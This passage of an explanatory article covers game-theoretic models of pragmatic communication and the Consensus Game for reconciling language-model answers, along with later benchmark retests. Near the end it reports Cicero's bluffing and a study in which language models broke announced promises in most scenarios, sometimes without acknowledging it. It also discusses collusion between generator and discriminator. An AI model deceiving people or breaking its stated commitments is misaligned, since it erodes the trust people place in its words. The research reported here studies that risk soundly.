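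The Complex task shows where ReCo's advantage comes from. It has three faces: one with only a mustache, one with glasses and a mustache, and one with a hat and glasses. A listener who hears "mustache" should favor the face with only a mustache, since a literal speaker would always use that word for it but only half the time for the other mustached face. Interpreting "glasses" takes more reasoning. It should suggest the face with glasses and a mustache because, as Zaslavsky and colleagues explain, a speaker who meant the face with the hat could have said "hat", while no single word identifies the face with glasses and a mustache.

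The published correlations make it possible to estimate what people answered. If nobody chose a face that lacked the named feature, the human data come down to two shares, one for "glasses" and one for "mustache". The scores of the literal listener, best response and RSA then imply the values in the last row:

| | "Glasses" taken to mean the face with glasses and a mustache | "Mustache" taken to mean the face with only a mustache |
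|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best response | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| RSA, best setting | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| ReCo | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| People, estimated | about 0.57 | about 0.93 |

By this estimate, people readily drew the easier inference and barely drew the harder one. RSA can't easily match both results. After one round, its figure for "mustache" is 0.67 for any α, and extra rounds raise that figure but also raise the one for "glasses".

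ReCo can give the speaker and listener different values of λ. In Jacob and colleagues' example, λ is 1 for the speaker and 0.1 for the listener. The speaker stays close to the default, saying "glasses" for the target face 53% of the time instead of 50%, while the listener responds decisively. If the speaker stayed at the default, the listener's final policy would give 0.50 and 0.84. Searching for an equilibrium changes one of these predictions by 0.05 and leaves the other unchanged. In the one task where ReCo beats RSA, then, most of its success comes from a single, slightly noisy step of reasoning about a literal speaker. This is much stronger evidence for allowing speakers and listeners different settings than for equilibrium.

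The choice of human data can matter more than the choice of model. Zaslavsky and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.98 for RSA on a game with the same vocabulary, while Jacob and colleagues report 0.95. This gap is about three times ReCo's overall lead. Zaslavsky and colleagues used answers collected by Vogel, Gomez Emilsson and colleagues (2014) in *Learning to Reason Pragmatically with Cognitive Limitations*. Their best RSA setting lies within the range that Jacob and colleagues searched, so the human answers, or the way the researchers tallied them, probably differ.

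In *Teasing apart models of pragmatics using optimal reference game design*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2022) argue that games made by hand often fail to separate models because the models' predictions are so similar. They used a program to search all suitable vocabularies of four words and four pictures for the game on which the predictions differed most. In the game it chose for comparing RSA, rate-distortion RSA and iterated best response, participants saw trays of objects and read the word "ball". Two trays had a ball. One held three objects, and the other held only the ball and an object that appeared on no other tray, such as an apple.

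RSA at ordinary settings predicts that listeners will choose the tray with three objects, because the speaker could have said "apple" for the tray with two. Of 119 participants, 71.4% chose the tray with two objects and 22.7% chose the tray with three. Rate-distortion RSA predicted this preference, and its predictions had a correlation of 1.000 with the answers, compared with 0.958 for iterated best response and 0.933 for RSA. Three of the four authors had proposed rate-distortion RSA.

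Nobody has reported ReCo's score on this game. A literal speaker says "ball" half the time for the tray with two objects and a third of the time for the tray with three, so a ReCo listener facing a near-literal (high-λ) speaker would share the human preference. If the speaker's λ is small, the speaker tends to say "apple" for the two-object tray, and the prediction can reverse. The game would therefore test whether the high speaker λ that suits the Complex task also works elsewhere.

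### Colors in Context

The last test uses richer language from Colors in Context, a dataset of games in which one person describes one of three color patches in free text and another has to pick it out. Will Monroe and colleagues introduced the dataset in 2017, and it contains 46,994 utterances from 948 games. Jacob and colleagues used 80% of the data to train two neural networks, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The listener network takes an utterance and three colors and guesses the target, and the speaker network takes the colors and the target and writes a description.

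ReCo needs a finite set of utterances, so for each item the speaker network generated five candidates for each of the three colors. Adding the human speaker's description made a game with 16 utterances and three meanings. The two networks supplied the default policies. The score is the percentage of items on which a model picked the color the human speaker meant.

| | ReCo | RSA | Rate-distortion RSA | Best response | Literal listener |
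|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 85.17 | 84.18 | 84.18 | 75.90 | 84.88 |
| Test | 83.62 | 83.41 | 83.41 | 74.28 | 83.34 |

On about 4,700 test items, ReCo got about 13 more right than the literal listener and about 10 more than RSA. Because all the models faced the same items, whether these leads are statistically significant depends on how many items one model got right and the other got wrong. By the usual standard, the lead over the literal listener would be significant if there were fewer than about 45 such items, or 1% of the test set, and the lead over RSA if there were fewer than about 26. Jacob and colleagues don't give these counts, and they describe the result cautiously, as matching or perhaps slightly improving on earlier models.

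There was little room for improvement because the "literal" listener had already learned much of the pragmatics. It takes all three colors as input and was trained on descriptions that people wrote with those colors in view. The result shows that ReCo, unlike best response, can work with defaults learned from data without making them worse. It provides little evidence about whether people reach their interpretations by anything like equilibrium reasoning.

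### How far people reason

Jäger doubted that Nash equilibrium applies to conversations that happen only once. Jacob and colleagues reply that two people who share a default can reach a regularized equilibrium near it without having interacted before. This answers the objection when the default is strong enough to leave one equilibrium, or when both people settle ties in the same way. It also requires each person's behavior to fit the other's final policy, as if both had followed the reasoning to its end.

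The estimate for "glasses" suggests that most people don't follow it that far, although an average can hide large differences between people. Franke and Degen, in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, point out that models fitted to a whole population's answers implicitly treat everyone as alike. A share of 0.57 could mean that everyone leans slightly toward the right face, or that one person in seven always works out the inference and the rest guess. Mayn found in a doctoral dissertation that people do differ. Logical reasoning ability and the ability to reason about other people's mental states predicted success in a reference game of this kind, while working memory did not.

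An experiment with a different task supports another part of ReCo, the idea that speakers consider what both players stand to gain. In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, Yun, Stacy and Gao (2021) had 28 students play a game on a grid and analyzed the results of 21. The student knew which of five colored shapes was the target and could either walk to it or send a partner one word, such as "circle" or "red". Reaching the target earned 40 cents, each step by either player cost 5 cents, and words were free. The partner was a program, though the students were told it was intelligent and wanted to help.

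A barrier could make one of the competing shapes hard for the partner to reach. If the student and partner thought as a team, they would treat that shape as the student's responsibility, leaving one word that could only mean the target. In the simpler trials, students chose this word 91.4% of the time when the barrier was near the partner and 77.1% when it was near themselves. A version of RSA that included the partner's walking effort predicted the opposite effect, with the rate falling from 17.5% to zero when the barrier was near the partner. In harder trials, which required one more step of pragmatic reasoning, the barrier's position did not significantly affect students' choices (65.4% against 62.6%).

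These results fit a speaker who considers shared payoffs but reasons only a few steps. They don't test ReCo directly, since ReCo's players receive separate payoffs and can only speak and guess. The RSA simulation was also a weak baseline, because its speaker assumed that its partner understood words literally.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), by Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Andreas, treats the amount of reasoning a person does as a hidden quantity to estimate from behavior. ReCo has no such quantity. A large λ can make a player look like a shallow reasoner, as it does for the speaker in the Complex task, but it does so by penalizing departures from ordinary usage. The model still assumes that the other player correctly anticipates the resulting behavior.

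## The Consensus Game and communication by AI systems

A month before they posted ReCo, Jacob, Farina and Andreas, working with Yikang Shen of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, used the same mathematics to try to reconcile the conflicting answers that a language model can give to a single question. Such a model assigns probabilities to text. A user can ask it a question and take the most probable answer, or show it a possible answer and ask whether that answer is correct. These two methods often give conflicting results. Quanta Magazine's *Game Theory Can Make AI More Correct and Efficient* compares this to having a friend who gives one answer to "What's the capital of Peru?" and another to "Is Lima the capital of Peru?"

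### One model in both roles

Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, turned the two kinds of query into the players of a signaling game. The generator produces answers and the discriminator judges them. A round has three steps:

1. A fair coin toss picks "correct" or "incorrect".
2. The generator sees the result and chooses an answer from a fixed list, aiming for a right or a wrong one accordingly.
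3. The discriminator sees the answer but not the coin, and guesses how the coin landed.

Both players earn 1 if the guess matches the toss and 0 if it doesn't. Each part of the game corresponds to a part of ReCo:

| ReCo | Consensus Game |
|---|---|
| Meaning | "Correct" or "incorrect", each with probability 1/2 |
| Utterance | Candidate answer |
| Speaker | Generator |
| Listener | Discriminator |
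| Default semantics | The language model's own probabilities |

To get the generator's default, the researchers prompt the model twice, once with "Answer:" and once with "Incorrect Answer:". If P(y | v) is the probability of answer y under prompt v, the default is

τ_G(y | v) ∝ P(y | v) / [P(y | correct) + P(y | incorrect)]

Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born. Under the ordinary prompt, the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.4 and "Honolulu" 0.3. Under the prompt for a wrong answer, it gives "Chicago" 0.6 and "Honolulu" 0.1. Ranking by the ordinary prompt alone puts Chicago first. The formula gives Chicago a weight of 0.4/1.0 = 0.40 and Honolulu a weight of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so Honolulu ranks first. The division removes the advantage of answers that are likely under both prompts. A similar division for the discriminator corrects for a tendency to rate every answer as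 correct.

Jacob and colleagues then run piKL-Hedge for 5,000 rounds, with λ and the learning rate both at 0.1, and choose the answer that scores highest under the final policies. They call this procedure Equilibrium-Ranking. It leaves the language model unchanged. A round takes about 40 microseconds with the usual four answers, so the game adds about 0.2 seconds per question.

### Agreement and truth

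Suppose the generator says "Nairobi" when the coin toss requires a correct answer and "Honolulu" when it requires an incorrect one, and the discriminator interprets the answers accordingly. This is an equilibrium for the same reason that the swapped color vocabulary is. The reward depends only on whether the discriminator recovers the result of the coin toss, so any knowledge of Obama's birthplace must come from the defaults.

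The defaults don't always prevent a false consensus. As with the color patches, agreement on Nairobi can remain a regularized equilibrium even when both defaults favor Honolulu.

When either consensus is possible, the players' starting beliefs determine which one they reach. Suppose the generator's default favors Nairobi with probability 0.6 and the discriminator's favors Honolulu with probability 0.8, with the preferences reversed for "incorrect". Under the update rule, both players end up favoring Honolulu with probability of about 0.99. If the generator instead favors Nairobi at 0.8 and the discriminator favors Honolulu at 0.6, both settle on Nairobi just as strongly. In both cases, the players adopt the answer of whichever one was more confident at the start, and their final probabilities don't reveal the initial disagreement.

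Later researchers tried to change the game so that it would not reward bad agreements. In *Truth or Deceit?*, Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024) were concerned about collusion, in which the generator's answer stops depending on the coin. Their Bayesian Decoding Game requires the generator to behave differently for "correct" and "incorrect". This excludes collusion but not the Nairobi equilibrium, where the generator's behavior does differ. Zhang and colleagues still rely on the model's initial probabilities to steer the players toward a good outcome.

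Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, object that a discriminator can gain by calling a wrong answer correct if the generator does the same. They use several different language models as judges and reward each by comparing its verdicts with the others'. For each pair of judges, they split the questions into two batches. In each batch, they multiply the number of answers both judges approve by the number both reject, then subtract the number only the first approves times the number only the second approves. The reward is the product of the two batches' results. A judge that approves everything gets no reward, because it never rejects an answer and so both products in each batch are zero.

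Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting maximizes a judge's expected reward, assuming among other things that the judges' errors are independent. But a judge who reverses every verdict earns the same reward, because both batch results change sign and their product stays the same. An honest judge can also be mistaken, because honesty here means only reporting what the judge believes.

### Where the 2023 gains came from

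Jacob and colleagues tested Equilibrium-Ranking on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, a language model Meta released in 2023. The multiple-choice benchmarks covered school science (ARC), reading comprehension (RACE), academic subjects (MMLU), and helpful, honest and harmless replies (HHH). The table gives accuracy in percent. The two middle columns show the players' defaults before they play the game.

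| Benchmark and model | Ordinary ranking | Normalized generator | Normalized discriminator | Equilibrium-Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, 7B | 68.2 | 69.5 | 52.5 | 71.5 |
| ARC-Easy, 13B | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 13B | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-Middle, 7B | 57.7 | 60.4 | 51.5 | 63.5 |
| RACE-Middle, 13B | 60.1 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 68.6 |
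| RACE-High, 7B | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| RACE-High, 13B | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| HHH, 7B | 59.3 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 71.5 |
| HHH, 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, the 7B model gained 11 points over ordinary ranking. The normalized generator, which compares the "correct" and "incorrect" prompts, accounts for 9.2 of them, and the game added 1.8. Even without the game, the normalized generator outscored LLaMA-65B (56.0) and Google's PaLM-540B (53.0). This qualifies the paper's most striking claim, that Equilibrium-Ranking lets a 7B model outperform much larger ones.

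Equilibrium-Ranking beat the better of its two defaults in 10 of the 12 rows, by 1.4 to 3.9 points. Even this gain may not require an equilibrium. The simplest alternative would be to multiply the two normalized defaults together, but Jacob and colleagues don't report testing it. Their closest baseline multiplies the raw probabilities.

Equilibrium-Ranking's largest failure was on HHH with the 13B model, where a weak generator lowered its score to 8.1 points below the discriminator's. With λ set to 0.01 for the generator and 1 for the discriminator, it scored 70.6. These settings make the generator follow the discriminator, so choosing them requires knowing in advance which player to trust.

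The game made less difference when the model had to write its own answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the researchers sampled 20 solutions per problem. Equilibrium-Ranking scored 15.1 at 7B and 23.0 at 13B, compared with 14.7 and 22.5 for a majority vote, differences about as large as the variation between runs. MIT News' *Using ideas from game theory to improve the reliability of language models* attributes the difficulty to the model's inability to generate wrong answers, which the game needs for comparison. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the 13B model improved from 33.1 to 39.8, but the discriminator alone reached 39.1.

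### Retests on newer models

Two later teams used Equilibrium-Ranking as a baseline for their own methods. Chen and colleagues applied it to three newer 7B models and took a majority vote. In *Safety Game*, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026) tested it on five models. Their own method scores each candidate for helpfulness and risk, then chooses the most helpful mix that keeps expected risk under a limit. The table shows some of the results in percent.

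| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary ranking | Equilibrium-Ranking | The team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Three 7B models | 77.0 | 77.5 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | Three 7B models | 60.0 | 59.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Three 7B models | 18.1 | 16.5 | 22.5 |
| HHH | Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2 | 62.0 | 67.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| SafetyBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5 | 41.5 | 56.1 |
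| SafetyBench | GPT-OSS-20B | 42.4 | 42.7 | 60.1 |

The large gains of 2023 did not recur. Equilibrium-Ranking's advantage over ordinary ranking on ARC-Challenge shrank from 11 points to half a point. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh found that it did worse than ordinary ranking in 10 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark across HHH, TruthfulQA and SafetyBench. On SafetyBench, Llama-3.1-8B scored lower with Equilibrium-Ranking than with either default that went into the game, which scored 45.6 and 43.9.

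Both teams stood to benefit from a weak baseline, and Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tuned their own method's risk limit on a small sample from each task. More than half of the lead that Chen and colleagues report on ARC-Challenge could also come from one strong discriminator, since Qwen2.5-7B, one of their three models, scored 82.9 in that role before any game.

In *Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering*, Hagen, Müller and colleagues (2026) retested the approach more sympathetically, since they were extending the Bayesian Decoding Game. Their models answered open questions about medical images, choosing from up to eight sampled answers. Because these could include synonyms such as "liver" and "hepatic region", the researchers let the game stop once the players disagreed only about near-synonyms. On radiology questions, accuracy rose by 3.5 points for a 2B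 model and 3.8 for a 4B model, but fell by 1.2 for an 8B model. At 4B, the discriminator scored slightly higher alone (40.9) than with the game (40.3).

Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Nash Equilibrium Text*, use equilibrium differently, to revise a draft. Their players are the positions in a text, and each chooses the word or word fragment that is most probable given the rest of the text. The text is at equilibrium when no single replacement would make it more probable. In their example, Madrid replaces Barcelona in the draft "The city of Barcelona is the capital of Spain", which makes the text 1.26 times as probable. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, a model with 396 million parameters scored 61.8 with this method and 43.9 when it filled in the whole answer at once.

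The positions in a text have no private meaning to convey, so this game rewards how well a text fits together rather than how well a listener understands it. It also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to re-evaluate every position for each replacement. As in the Consensus Game, the starting point affects which equilibrium the players reach. Jafari and colleagues note that a more probable text isn't necessarily correct.

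### From answering questions to talking with people

There are reasons besides test scores to base AI communication on game theory. A model trained to predict text has no explicit goal of being understood. A signaling game adds that goal, and the penalty keeps the solution close to the usage the model learned from human writing. Solving the game takes little computation once the candidates and their probabilities are available.

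So far, both players in the Consensus Game have been the same model. Andreas told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the main benefit would come from longer conversations, and that "the next step is to have an AI interact with a person". Jacob described Equilibrium-Ranking to MIT News as "a first step" toward combining strategic decision-making with language generation.

Equilibrium-Ranking chooses one answer from a short list, so it can't help if every candidate is wrong. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh argue that this restriction is reasonable because many deployed systems work the same way, by sampling several replies and keeping the best or by choosing among available tools. That defense is fair for single decisions, but the Consensus Game doesn't model how each reply in a conversation changes what the other person knows and may say next.

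*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests how well people understand a model's clues. In its game, the speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue. A human speaker's clue for 70 was "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76. The best models came close to human accuracy as listeners without RSA, and adding it did not improve their accuracy significantly. Some of these models already compared alternative clues when they reasoned step by step.

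As speakers, the models benefited more. The researchers sampled 32 possible clues from a model and reweighted them with one step of RSA-style reasoning:

S(u | m) ∝ S₀(u | m) · L₀(m | u)

S₀ is the model's ordinary probability of giving the clue, and L₀ is the probability that a model listener would recover the number from it. Like ReCo, this formula combines ordinary usage with the listener's expected success, but it stops after one step. The table shows the average distance between guess and target (lower is better) for clues from the model Qwen3 32B and from people.

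| Listener | Direct clue | Direct clue with RSA | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning with RSA | Human clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.39 | 7.66 | 12.25 | 6.79 | 9.85 |
| People | 15.48 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 11.61 | 8.98 |

RSA helped whether Qwen3 or people did the guessing. Clues chosen with RSA beat human clues when Qwen3 guessed, but human clues were clearly better when people guessed. A test in which a model plays both roles can therefore overstate how well people will understand it, which is a reason for caution about any game between two copies of one model.

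All of these signaling games also assume that both players gain from being understood. In Diplomacy, where piKL-Hedge originated, this is not guaranteed. Farina worked on Cicero, a Diplomacy program from Meta that negotiates with people in ordinary language. In the May 2026 MIT News profile *Games people — and machines — play*, he says that the team designed Cicero to refuse alliances that were not in its interest, and that it could use other players' incentives to recognize likely lies. He also says that machines are now "far better at bluffing than humans", and that he is excited to see algorithms for strategic reasoning become part of AI more broadly. He was speaking about strategic games, not ReCo or the Consensus Game.

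Language models don't reliably do what they said they would when players' interests diverge. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six games where players announce an action and then choose one in private. In one game, each player starts with five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. With three players, a contributed token returns only half a token to its owner, so each player earns the most by keeping everything, whatever they promised.

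Across the six games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. For most models, the written reasoning behind most broken promises showed little or no awareness of breaking one.

The experiment made it easy to break promises. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen their own commitments. Each game lasted one round, so the models had no reputation to protect, and the researchers prompted them to maximize their own payout. The results show that a listener can't assume a speaker shares its interests, but they don't show how often models deceive people in ordinary use.

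ReCo's formula could describe such a speaker if the speaker's own payoff replaced the reward for being understood. The penalty for unusual usage would then serve as a penalty for lying. Suppose that, by default, speakers who intend to keep their tokens say "I will contribute" only 1% of the time. The penalty for always saying it would be λ · ln 100, or 0.46 at λ = 0.1. A speaker who stood to gain more than that would still do better by always lying than by following the default. Developers could raise λ to discourage this in their own systems, but they cannot control the λ of the other party to the conversation.
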